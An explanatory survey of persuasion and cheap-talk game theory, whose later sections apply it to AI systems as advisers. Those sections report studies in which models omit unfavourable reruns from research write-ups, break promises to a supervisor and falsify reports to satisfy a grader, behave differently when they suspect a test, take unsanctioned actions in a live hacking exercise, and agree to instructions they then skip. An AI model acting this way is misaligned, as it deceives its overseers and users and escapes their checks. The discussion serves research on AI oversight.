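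Suppose a candidate took two tests, with scores that are independent and uniform on [0,1]. An employer wants to hire him if the scores average at least 0.5, but he can show her only one. If she hired anyone who showed a score above 0.5, she would make the wrong decision in a quarter of cases. The best rule requires a score above 2/3 and reduces her errors to a sixth of cases.

She would follow this rule even if she had not committed to it. Candidates show their better score, so when she sees a score of t, the other is equally likely to be anything from 0 to t. The average is high enough if the other score is at least 1 − t, which has probability (2t − 1)/t. This probability is more than half exactly when t is above 2/3.

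In another example, a television producer wants a guest with strong views. Of the candidates, 20 percent are hawks, 20 percent are doves, 30 percent are pretenders who can argue either side, and 30 percent know nothing and can only stay silent. Her best rule is to invite anyone who argues a position, which is a mistake only when the guest is a pretender. But if all the pretenders argued the dovish side, they would outnumber the real doves, and she would no longer want to invite a dovish candidate. She would still want to follow the rule if the pretenders split evenly between the two sides, because 4/7 of those arguing each side would then be sincere. The pretenders are willing to split because either argument gets them invited.

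Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the listener's best rule always has this property when there are finitely many states and she can only accept or reject. Suppose most people who make some accepted argument do not deserve acceptance. If some of them could switch to another accepted argument whose deserving speakers outnumber its undeserving ones, they can do so in an equilibrium, as the pretenders do. If none could switch, the listener would do better to reject the arguments they use, so her rule was not the best.

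The listener also doesn't need to randomize when deciding whether to accept an argument. If a group of speakers' best available argument succeeds half the time, she can raise that probability without loss when most of them deserve acceptance, and lower it otherwise. In the 2004 model, however, random checks often help her, because a speaker who knew which fact she would check could lie about the other.

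Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, extends both results to listeners with more than two options. The extension requires the listener's payoff to be a concave function of the speaker's payoff, meaning that each further gain to the speaker benefits the listener less or harms the listener more. This condition always holds when there are only two options.

### Several senders competing for one prize

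Often a receiver must choose among several senders. In *Mechanisms with Evidence*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) consider a dean who has one post to give to a department. Every department wants it, and some can prove how much good it would do there. The dean again gains nothing from commitment or lotteries if the departments' information is independent and her payoff is a weighted sum of the departments' payoffs, with weights that depend on what each department knows.

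Suppose the value of the post is uniform on [0,1] in both history and physics. History has proof of its value half the time, and physics has proof nine times in ten. By the earlier calculation for senders who may have nothing to show, the dean estimates the value at 0.41 if history is silent and at 0.24 if physics is. Her best rule favours history because its silence is weaker evidence of a low value. History gets the post unless physics proves a value above 0.41, and then the department with the higher proven value gets it. She would make the same choices if she had not announced the rule.

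Ben-Porath and colleagues also allow senders to want opposite things. For example, a manager may need to assign a task without knowing which employees want it and which hope to avoid it. Their theorem still holds if the two groups have exactly opposite preferences. It also implies that a receiver in this position should not pay for the power to commit. Each sender's best strategy does not depend on what the others know or do.

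### Conditions under which commitment pays again

Commitment can help a receiver who has three options. Glazer and Rubinstein give an example that could describe a firm with a senior post and a junior one. Forty percent of applicants suit only the senior post and 60 percent only the junior one, but all of them prefer the senior post to the junior one, and the junior one to nothing. Applicants who suit the junior post can prove it, while the others can prove nothing. The firm gains 1 from a good match, loses 1 from a bad match and gets 0 if it hires nobody.

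With commitment, the firm can promise the junior post to anyone who proves that he suits it and reject everyone else, for an average payoff of 0.6. But once an applicant shows no proof, the firm knows that he suits the senior post and wants to hire him for it. If applicants expected that, nobody would show proof, and the firm could do no better than giving everyone the junior post, for a payoff of 0.2. The theorem of Hart and colleagues does not apply, because the intermediate option, the junior post, is the worst one for applicants who suit the senior post.

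A lottery would raise the firm's payoff further. Suppose applicants value the senior post at 2 and the junior post at 1, and the firm gives the senior post to half of those without proof. An applicant who suits the junior post is indifferent between proving it and entering the lottery, and so is willing to prove it. The firm gets 0.8, but it has to turn away half of the applicants it knows to be suitable for the senior post.

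Commitment can also help the receiver when senders with different information want different things. In an example from Hart and colleagues, half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and half have bad evidence and are worth 30. The professors with bad evidence now want a salary as close as possible to 50, because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. Without commitment, they hide their evidence, since they earn at least 45 by staying silent and 30 by revealing it. The dean pays everyone 45, and her average squared error is 225.

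If the dean can commit, she can offer 30 for bad evidence and 75 for silence. A professor with bad evidence prefers 30, which is 20 below his ideal, to 75, which is 25 above it. The dean does even better with 35 and 65, which leave him indifferent between showing the evidence and hiding it, and cut her average squared error to 25. But after seeing his evidence she would rather pay 30, and after silence she would rather pay 60. If he expected those salaries, he would hide the evidence.

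Hancart gives a condition that explains the difference between the two salary examples. When the sender has finitely many strategies, the receiver does not need commitment if small changes to her best rule change her payoff only slightly. In the first example, if the dean cut the salary for bad evidence from 50 to 49.9, the professor would hide the evidence and collect 50, which would barely change her payoff. In the second, if she cut it from 35 to 34.9, he would hide the evidence and collect 65, and her loss would jump from 25 to 625.

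Hancart also shows that commitment can help when all senders rank the outcomes the same way but feel differently about risk. Suppose a foundation makes small, medium and large grants. Weak applicants have evidence of their weakness, and strong ones have none. Weak applicants value a medium grant as much as a gamble with a 70 percent chance of a large grant and a 30 percent chance of a small one, while strong applicants prefer the gamble. The foundation can promise a medium grant to anyone who admits weakness and the gamble to everyone else. With 40 percent strong applicants and payoffs that fit Hancart's example, its average payoff rises from 1.54 to 1.58. The foundation has to keep both promises, even though it would rather give a small grant to an applicant who has just admitted weakness.

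### Letting the adviser choose

Without evidence, any sender can send any message. A rule that assigns an action to each message then works as a menu of actions, since the sender will send whichever message produces the action he likes best. The receiver gets the same result by letting him choose the action himself, within limits she sets. Economists call this delegation, and Bengt Holmström developed the theory in work he began in the 1970s and published in 1984.

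A menu does not help the judge, because the prosecutor would choose conviction from any menu that offered it. The lawmaker with two possible reforms can gain if she can commit to a lottery. She could promise to pass reform 1 whenever the think tank recommends it, and reform 2 only half the times it is recommended. Either recommendation then gives the think tank an expected payoff of 1, so it is willing to tell the truth. The lawmaker's average payoff is 3.75, compared with 3.33 in cheap talk, but she has to reject reform 2 half the time even though she knows it is good. The scheme depends on her knowing exactly how much the think tank likes each reform.

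Delegation is more useful with the head of department, who wants more money when his department needs more. If he sets the budget himself, he always takes 0.08 more than the department needs, so the receiver's loss is 0.08² = 0.0064. With three-interval cheap talk, her loss is 0.0263. Under delegation, she accepts a small, constant excess in return for a budget that follows every change in need.

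She can do slightly better by capping the budget at 0.92. He then gets his ideal budget for any need up to 0.84 and takes 0.92 for any greater need. Her loss is still 0.0064 for each need up to 0.84. Above 0.84, her average loss is about 0.0021, a third as large, because the cap is too generous for some departments and too tight for others. Her overall average loss is 0.84 × 0.0064 + 0.16 × 0.0021, or about 0.0057.

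| b = 0.08 | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk, three intervals | 0.0263 | 0.0327 |
| Sender chooses freely | 0.0064 | 0 |
| Sender chooses up to 0.92 | 0.0057 | 0.0014 |
| Sender commits to honest reports | 0 | 0.0064 |

Both sides prefer either form of delegation to cheap talk. The receiver would like the sender to be the one to commit, but the sender would rather be free to choose.

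### Why a cap is the best limit

The cap should be 0.92 because it affects only departments that need between 0.84 and 1, and these need 0.92 on average. A higher cap would give the departments it affects too much on average, and a lower one too little. The receiver doesn't need to set a minimum budget, since the department head never asks for too little.

Banning budgets in the middle of the range would also hurt her. Suppose she ruled out everything between 0.45 and 0.55. A head who wanted slightly less than 0.5 would take 0.45, and one who wanted slightly more would take 0.55. The budgets chosen would still exceed the need by 0.08 on average, but the excess would vary more. Her average loss in these cases would rise from 0.0064 to about 0.0072.

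Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano worked out the best menus for quadratic losses in 1991. Maria Goltsman and colleagues showed in 2009 that lotteries do not improve on them in the uniform example. Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek studied more general preferences in 2008 and found conditions under which the best menu is a single interval. When these conditions fail, the best menu may have gaps.

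### When delegation fails

Wouter Dessein compared full delegation with cheap talk in 2002. In the uniform example, the receiver's loss in a cheap-talk equilibrium with N intervals is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

With two or more intervals, the second term alone is at least b², the receiver's loss under full delegation. She therefore does better to let the adviser decide whenever he could convey anything by cheap talk.

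Once the bias b is 0.25 or more, cheap talk conveys nothing, so a receiver who does not delegate chooses 0.5 every time. Full delegation is better than this only if b is below about 0.29. Delegation with the best cap, 1 − b, is better for any b below 0.5.

| Bias b | Receiver's loss from best cheap talk | From full delegation | From delegation with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 | 0.0057 |
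| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

As the bias grows, the cap binds more often and leaves the adviser less to decide. When the bias reaches 0.5, the adviser would always choose the cap, so the receiver is in effect making the decision herself.

Uncertainty about the adviser's motives can also increase the receiver's loss. Under full delegation, not knowing the direction of the bias does no harm, because an error of 0.08 causes the same loss in either direction. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that the department head wants as much money as possible whatever the need, the best cap falls from 0.92 to about 0.75, and the receiver's loss rises from 0.0057 to about 0.023. The lower cap limits how much such a department head can take, but it also restricts reasonable ones.

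These figures also apply only if the receiver can tolerate small errors. Suppose that exceeding the need by more than 0.05 would permanently bankrupt her organisation. With a cap of 0.92, the department head would bankrupt it 87 percent of the time. Any other menu is also unsafe if he would choose different budgets from it for different needs. He switches to the larger of two budgets when the need is 0.08 below their midpoint, so at that point the larger budget exceeds the need by more than 0.08. The only safe rule is a fixed budget of 0.05 or less. Cheap talk has the same problem, because he still chooses among the budgets that his messages produce. To match the budget to the need safely, she would require proof or a sender who was bound to be honest.

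### Whether the receiver will keep her word

In the evidence games of Hart and colleagues, the dean has no reason to break her promise, because the salary she promised is the one she wants to pay once she has seen the evidence or its absence. She only needs professors to expect the truth-leaning equilibrium, and publishing the pay scale might help create that expectation.

Under delegation, the receiver usually wants to break her promise. If the department head asks for 0.58, she can infer that he needs 0.50, and she would like to cut the budget. The same is true whenever his need is below 0.84. If he expects her to give in to this temptation, he will exaggerate further, and their communication becomes cheap talk again.

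Concern for future dealings may be enough to stop her. Cutting one budget to the true need reduces her loss by 0.0064, but if the department head then goes back to cheap talk, her loss rises by about 0.0206 on each later budget. She will keep her word if each budget matters at least 24 percent as much to her as the one before. The department head can see immediately whether he got the budget he chose, whereas in the reputation models for senders, someone has to find out later whether a report was true.

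In 1999, George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy argued that delegation inside firms generally rests on promises of this kind. Formal authority stays with the boss, who can always overrule a subordinate, so the subordinate has real power only as long as the boss values the relationship. Delegation is more secure when the receiver gives up the ability to interfere, for example by transferring the money at the start of the year and learning only afterwards how the department spent it.

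Promises to use a lottery are harder to enforce. If the lawmaker passes reform 2 on a particular occasion, nobody can tell whether she tossed a coin or did what she wanted. She has the same problem as a prosecutor who promises to accuse 3/7 of innocent defendants, and could solve it the same way, with a random draw that both sides can see.

A promise to carry out expensive checks is also hard to keep, as it was for the judge who had to pay for inspections. The receiver in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) deters lies by committing to audits that never catch anyone. She could hire an auditor whose fee depends on carrying out the inspections, but this would work only if she couldn't cancel the contract.

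## How language models behave when cast as senders

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models as senders. Unlike the department head, who has a real interest in getting 0.08 more than his department needs, the models were assigned their interest in one line of a prompt. Each prompt gave the true state to six decimal places, the bias and the sender's payoff rule, and asked for one short message to the receiver. The researchers used 200 states, five levels of bias and three wordings: one neutral, one telling the model to maximize its own payoff, and one stressing accuracy and honesty. Including follow-up runs, they collected 39,569 messages.

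Theory predicts that the sender's messages will sort states into coarse categories, at most three when the bias is 0.08. The models instead revealed almost everything. The table shows the share of uncertainty about the state that their messages removed, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation.

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
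| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.5 |

These averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 percent of its messages. Informativeness fell as the bias grew but stayed far above the equilibrium level.

### State plus bias

Most messages were a single number, the state plus the bias. A model told that a department needs 0.50 and that the bias is 0.08 would typically answer 0.58. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. This figure pools the three prompt wordings, so the models must have added the bias almost every time even when the prompt stressed honesty. Shifting the prompt's emphasis from payoff to honesty barely changed how much the models revealed.

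The models reported the state plus the bias, which is the best report for a sender who expects the receiver to take the number at face value. This is not an equilibrium, because once the receiver subtracts the bias, the sender gains by exaggerating further.

How much a receiver learns from a message depends on what else she knows. The receiver in the study was a statistical procedure fitted to messages paired with the true states, so it could estimate each model's offset and remove it. Someone who reads a single report and never sees the true figures cannot do that. The prompt also asked only for a message, so 0.58 could be a false statement of what the department needs or a frank request for a budget of that size. The scores measure how much a well-calibrated reader could recover from the messages, which is not quite honesty in the ordinary sense.

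This kind of receiver also explains why playing the equilibrium would not have helped the sender. The procedure adjusts to whatever rule a model follows, so the sender's loss is the same as if he had publicly committed to that rule, and a department head who commits to a rule does best by revealing everything. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results cannot show what the models would do where vagueness benefits the sender.

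### Producing the partition on request

In one follow-up, the researchers told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the cuts are. In another, they overstated that number by two, and no equilibrium has that many intervals. The table gives the share of messages that named an interval from the true equilibrium at a bias of 0.08.

| Model | Told three intervals (correct) | Told five intervals (impossible) |
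|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 0% |
| Each of the four non-reasoning models | 0% | 0% |

The reasoning models can thus produce the equilibrium at least some of the time, but none of them did so without the hint. Misunderstanding does not seem to be the reason, because they correctly identified both sides' ideal actions in 41 of 45 separate questions. Following the hint also raised the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

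Gemini was the only model that often overrode the impossible number and gave the true partition. GPT-5.5 may have worked out the cuts when the hint was correct, or it may have applied a memorized formula to whatever number it was given. The formula is standard and very likely appeared in the models' training data.

### How a decoder hid the result

The researchers' first analysis of these follow-up messages missed the partitions. Their planned decoder took the first number in each message and converted it to an estimate of the state with a single fitted line. This worked when the messages were bare numbers, but with the hint, the models mixed formats. The decoder then read "Interval 7" as 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51, and put both on the same scale.

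At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 named the exact intervals of the seven-part equilibrium in 80 percent of its messages, but the decoder estimated only two categories and an informativeness of 0.17. Decoding each message format separately, using the midpoint of a stated interval and the average state for a bare label, raised informativeness to 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53, and the estimated number of categories to six.

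The method for counting categories was also flawed. It applied a penalty of 5.3 for each extra category, but the data contained only about 17 units of variation to explain, so it could never find more than two categories. The researchers corrected the penalty and added a check that searches the text for stated intervals without fitting anything. The percentages in the table above come from that check, which makes them the most reliable numbers in the study.

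### Senders that learn from their payoffs

Nobody trained these eight models to play the game. Condorelli and Furlan had earlier simulated it with reinforcement-learning algorithms as both sender and receiver. Such algorithms adjust their behaviour according to the payoffs they receive. They communicated a good deal, though less as the bias increased.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) models a similar case theoretically. The sender keeps a running estimate of each message's payoff in each state and favours messages with higher estimates. The receiver always knows the sender's current rule and responds optimally. If their interests coincide, every stable outcome in the baseline version achieves at least 98 percent of the possible gain from communication. These outcomes generally fall short of full revelation because the sender keeps experimenting, which makes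 the receiver cautious about any single message.

When the sender is biased, no outcome is stable, including Crawford and Sobel's partitions. In the simulations, the sender used one message for all states above a threshold and revealed the lower states almost exactly, though its messages for them kept changing. In each of those lower states, the sender gained by switching to the message for the state just above. The receiver adjusted, and the sender began exaggerating again. Both still did better than they would have in the best equilibrium.

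The language models would start this race if they kept learning from a receiver who discounted their reports. The race does the receiver little harm here because she always knows the current rule. If she learned of each change late, she would set the budget too high until she caught up.

### Stated rules and promises that nothing enforces

A language model can also describe its own reporting rule, which looks like an easy way to commit to it. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models do this within the persuasive message. For example, a car seller might tell the buyer to assume that if the car is bad, there is an 80 percent chance he would still call it good. The buyer can then use Bayes' rule to decide how much to trust his claim that the car is good.

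In 1,000 cases where the persuader knew the payoffs, DeepSeek-V3.1 persuaded model receivers 98 percent of the time when it stated a rule and showed its calculations, compared with 38 percent when it used ordinary rhetoric.

The persuader is given the state before it writes, and nothing in the design makes it describe its rule honestly or follow it. A prosecutor who accused everyone could still announce that he accuses only 3/7 of innocent defendants, so a judge who considered the prosecutor's incentives would ignore the announcement. The success rates show that model receivers tend to treat a stated rule as true, but they are not evidence that stating a rule binds the sender.

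The receivers did not examine the reasoning very closely either. In a separate test with receivers instructed in the theory, messages succeeded 80 percent of the time when their calculations were correct and 56 percent when they were wrong, but messages with calculations irrelevant to the decision succeeded 75 percent of the time.

Training can teach a sender to exploit a receiver's systematic errors in updating beliefs. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) built prosecutor-and-court games from the records of London's Old Bailey and trained small models to persuade simulated courts, some of which made such errors. These models shifted beliefs 2.5 to 12 percent more than models trained only against Bayesian courts.

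Non-binding messages can be useful when they concern the sender's own plans. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small open-weight models played ten rounds of simple two-action games, such as the prisoner's dilemma. In half of the matches, the models exchanged one-sentence messages before every round. The models changed their action between rounds 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and less steady in five.

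Much of the improvement came from messages stopping two of the four models from switching back and forth between actions. Without messages, these two switched in nearly every round, even in a game where one action is better whatever the other player does. The models also had no hidden fact to report, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a biased adviser would tell the truth.

### From the game to deployment

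Models' openness in the budget game is weak evidence of how open a deployed model would be. In the game, the prompt assigns the model's preference, and the model sends one message with no later consequences. A deployed model's preferences, so far as it has any, come from training, and its readers may never learn the true state. Models do withhold information in richer settings. In the supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers with private information avoided disclosing it in about 47 percent of their turns, though a language model assigned those labels and human annotators did not validate them.

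*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes reports that models wrote about their own work. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. For example, if scores have a standard deviation of one point across runs, the best of five runs will beat the average by about 1.2 points.

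Both models recognized in their working notes that the reruns would inflate the scores. Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. The write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out what would have made the results look poor.

This resembles disclosure by a sender who can run secret tests and show only the favourable results. The models seem to have had a preference closer to the prosecutor's than to the department head's, since each write-up made the work look successful although the method had achieved little. A reader therefore could not correct for the bias by subtracting a constant. But the evidence comes from two models on one task, and Owen and Bye cannot tell how far the behaviour was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

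*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests more directly whose approval a model pursues. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that serves the developer and one that serves the grader behave identically. To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

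The researchers compared an early and a late checkpoint, or saved version, from the training of OpenAI's o3. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
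| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint also responded more strongly to the grader's supposed wishes in a second test, where it had an incentive to falsify regulatory reports. In coding tasks, the researchers made the grader's style preferences, such as the choice of quotation marks, conflict with those attributed to users, leadership and European law. Across four checkpoints, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences, while conflicts among the other three changed their behaviour comparatively little.

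These results suggest that the model's bias as a sender depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Crawford and Sobel's receiver knows the sender's bias, but to know the model's bias, a user would have to know what it believes about its grader, which may differ from one task to the next. Stating the payoffs in the prompt also complicates experiments, because a model may treat the prompt as a test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the prompt gave the grader and the user conflicting preferences. GPT-5.5 treated the prompt as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

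The o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the percentages do not describe a released product. The researchers instilled the beliefs artificially. The trend was weaker and less consistent in some of the coding tasks. The researchers checked whether the change came from later checkpoints absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer, and concluded that neither explained it.

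## What could bind an AI system's reports

Three papers from 2026 disagree about which model of communication fits an AI system that advises people. Hasani Balyani and colleagues choose cheap talk, because language models usually write after seeing the relevant input and cannot bind themselves to a reporting rule that an outsider has verified. Shin, in *The Compliance Gap*, considers Bayesian persuasion a closer match, because training shapes a model's text in advance to win approval. Hila, in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, ranks cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and Bayesian persuasion from least to most trustworthy.

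Hila's ranking fails in the prosecutor example, where the judge gets every verdict right under disclosure but only 70 in 100 under commitment, no more than with cheap talk. Under commitment, the receiver knows what a report means, but the sender still chooses the reporting rule that suits him. Hila also worries about this, specifically that developers use training to commit their models to keeping users engaged.

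### A fixed rule that the receiver cannot see

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training. Until the developer changes them, the same prompt gives the same probability of each possible answer. The developer has therefore chosen an information structure before the user asks anything, as a committed sender does. This is true even though the model writes only after seeing the facts, just as a forensic test gives its result only after the laboratory has the sample.

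The receiver's knowledge of the rule is missing. Kamenica and Lin define cheap talk and persuasion in terms of complete rules. The sender's rule, σ, is an information structure, and the receiver's rule, ρ, gives her response to each message. In a cheap-talk equilibrium, σ is best for the sender given ρ, and ρ is best for the receiver given σ. Persuasion does not require the first condition, because the receiver sees any change in σ and adjusts ρ to it.

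Now suppose that a developer optimizes σ in advance but users cannot observe it. Changing σ no longer changes ρ, so the developer picks a σ that does best against the response it expects. That restores the first condition, and only cheap-talk equilibria remain. Designing the whole rule at once gives the developer no advantage over choosing messages one at a time, because its expected payoff is a sum over states and the best rule is one that sends a best message in every state that can occur.

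For example, a developer could train a model to act as the prosecutor and accuse 3/7 of innocent defendants. If the judge convicted whenever the model accused someone, the developer would do better to train a model that accuses everyone, because it would win every case instead of 60 in 100. The judge cannot tell from a single accusation which of the two models made it, so she acquits.

Shin's experiments fit this argument better than they fit persuasion. Shin told six models to open each of 50 files individually. With the default wording, the models agreed at least 90 percent of the time, but none of the 60 sessions followed the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions and took a shortcut in each. Shin interprets the agreement as a persuasive signal designed by training. But a user who knew these figures would learn nothing from the agreement. That is closer to babbling,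 a reading Shin also mentions. The agreement can mislead only users who don't know the rule, whereas Bayesian persuasion assumes that users know it.

The observability argument assumes that the developer optimizes reports against users' responses and that users cannot discover the rule. Either assumption can fail. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, explains that models of security patrols usually let the defender commit because an attacker can watch the patrols repeatedly and learn their pattern. Users might learn a model's rule in the same way, since many people can query the same weights. But they can learn it only for questions whose answers eventually become known, and they have to start again when the developer changes the weights.

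### When the receiver sees the rule imperfectly

Users usually know something about a model, but how well they know its rule may matter. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Suppose a prosecutor can order either a careful test, which implicates every guilty defendant and 40 percent of innocent ones, or a rigged test, which implicates everyone. If the judge sees which test he ordered, he orders the careful one and wins 58 percent of his cases. Now suppose she sees only a description of the test, and the description is wrong one time in a hundred. If she is certain that he ordered the careful test, she will treat a description of the rigged one as an error and still convict anyone the test implicates. He can then order the rigged test and win every case. So if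 neither of them randomizes, he orders the rigged test and she, expecting this, acquits everyone.

*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* replies that Bagwell's claim depends on ruling out randomization. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a randomized equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation. In the prosecutor example, the prosecutor orders the rigged test in about one of every 2,000 cases, just often enough for the judge to take the description seriously. When the description is "rigged" and the test implicates the defendant, her posterior probability of guilt is exactly 0.5, and she convicts 57 percent of the time. As a result, the prosecutor wins about 57.8 percent of his cases with either test, almost as many as under perfect observation.

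Other work suggests that slight noise does little harm. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that, for typical payoffs, the game with slight noise has an equilibrium outcome close to one from the game without noise. The laboratory study *Perfect versus imperfect observability* varied the quality of the second mover's information and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

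A small cost of observation may be a greater problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a little to observe the leader's action, payoffs are the same as if she could not observe it. A judge who is sure which test the prosecutor ordered has no reason to pay for the description, and the prosecutor can exploit that. Commitment regains its value in models where players make occasional mistakes. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a randomized equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment when the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy.

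These replies help a receiver who has good information about the rule or can easily get it. Someone who sees only a model's answer has very little information about the rule, and few users will study a long technical report before asking a question.

### The developer's commitment and the model's

An AI system's reports depend on two parties. The developer chooses the weights and can replace them, while the model produces each message based on whatever preferences it acquired in training. Shin describes the developer as a hidden second principal, whose aims may differ from those of the user giving the instructions. A developer can sincerely promise honest reports and still train a model that misleads people, and even an honest model cannot stop its developer from replacing it.

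| Possible source of commitment | Whom it concerns | What it fixes or reveals | Who can see that | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published specification | Developer | How the developer wants the model to behave | Everyone | Announced rule of unknown reliability |
| Trained honesty | Model | A preference against lying | Nobody directly | Lying costs |
| Reputation | Developer | A reason to avoid exposure | Anyone who later learns the truth | Repeated communication |
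| Tests before release | Model | Behaviour on the test prompts | Testers | Partly observed commitment |
| Cryptographic proof | Developer | Which weights produced an answer | Anyone who checks the proof | One part of full commitment |
| Outside review | Mainly developer | Evidence behind the developer's claims | Reviewers | Mediation |
| Spot checks | Both | Some false reports | Checkers | Lie detection |
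| Access to reasoning | Model | Some of what led to an answer | Whoever has access | Disclosure, if training leaves the reasoning alone |

### Specifications, trained honesty and reputation

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, which includes being honest and using judgment in unclear cases. The document states OpenAI's aims rather than the rule that the weights implement. A user is like a judge who has read the prosecutor's announced test but doesn't know how often the prosecutor overrides it. Relying on judgment may produce better answers, but it also makes departures from the specification harder to identify.

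Independent measurement could supply the missing reliability figure. Shin cites SpecEval, a benchmark of how closely models follow their developers' specifications, and other research finding that conflicts within a specification reduce compliance.

Training a model not to lie resembles imposing Kartik's cost of lying, and reports become more truthful as that cost rises. But training can penalize only the lies that its grader detects. Shin proves that a reward based only on a model's text cannot distinguish between two models that write the same text but act differently. The proof does not show that training will produce the worse one, so it does not establish Shin's stronger claim that such a reward makes a gap between what a model says and what it does inevitable.

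Shin's results also vary too much for the gap to be inevitable. When told to, models recorded their reasons for each decision in 97 percent of sessions, but masked personal data before analysing it in only 4 percent. When Shin removed the tool for reading files in batches, compliance with the file-reading instruction rose from zero to 75 percent. A single correction fixed the problem in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. Honesty about one kind of action is therefore poor evidence of honesty about another. A dislike of lying does nothing to prevent omissions, such as the reruns missing from the research write-ups that Owen and Bye examined.

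Concern for its reputation can discourage a developer from allowing omissions as well as lies, provided that someone discovers them. A developer deals with many users at once, so a scandal over one answer can make even users who never saw that answer lose trust in it. Hila doubts that competition will make firms more honest, because a firm may attract more users with confident, fluent and flattering answers than with answers they can verify. Reputation also gives the developer no incentive to fix a fault in its model that neither it nor anyone else will notice.

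### Tests before release, and proof of which model ran

Tests let outsiders observe part of the rule a model follows, much as an attacker observes patrols. The same weights run in testing and in use, but the model can behave differently if something in the prompt indicates a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of that summer, lists as a limitation that such "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes.

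Tests can still be useful if a model sometimes knows it isn't being tested. Suppose a model playing the prosecutor accuses everyone when it can rule out a test, and otherwise reports truthfully. If it recognizes real cases at random, the judge should still convict on its accusations as long as it recognizes at most 3/7 of real cases. This is the threshold from the override model, and to apply it the judge needs an estimate of the share of real cases the model recognizes.

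That share can be hard to estimate even for people with access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from better training or from awareness of being tested. Users would have reason to expect the same improvement outside tests only if it came from better training.

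A user also learns little from test results if a different model answers her question. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that a routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model or an attacker might alter the text, and that users cannot reliably detect either from the output alone. In its prototype, FlashProve, the provider commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each response. The proof is a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a computation followed stated rules. It can keep some of the inputs secret.

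The proof supplies one part of commitment, because the provider can no longer swap the model without detection. It doesn't show how the model behaves, so a provider could prove that an accusation came from a particular model even if that model was trained to accuse everyone. The answer also depends on any hidden instructions in the prompt, which the user would need to know about separately. Proof and testing are therefore most useful together, because testers can describe the model's behaviour and the proof shows that the model they tested is the one in use.

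Overhead limits the use of provable inference for now. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts it at 70 to 95 times. That would be too much for ordinary conversation, but perhaps acceptable for a rare, high-stakes report.

### What outside reviewers can establish

Anthropic argues in its risk reports that the danger from its models is low, but the public versions omit some material. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the Claude Opus 4.6 report using its own measurements of the model's abilities and non-public evidence from Anthropic (METR, 2026).

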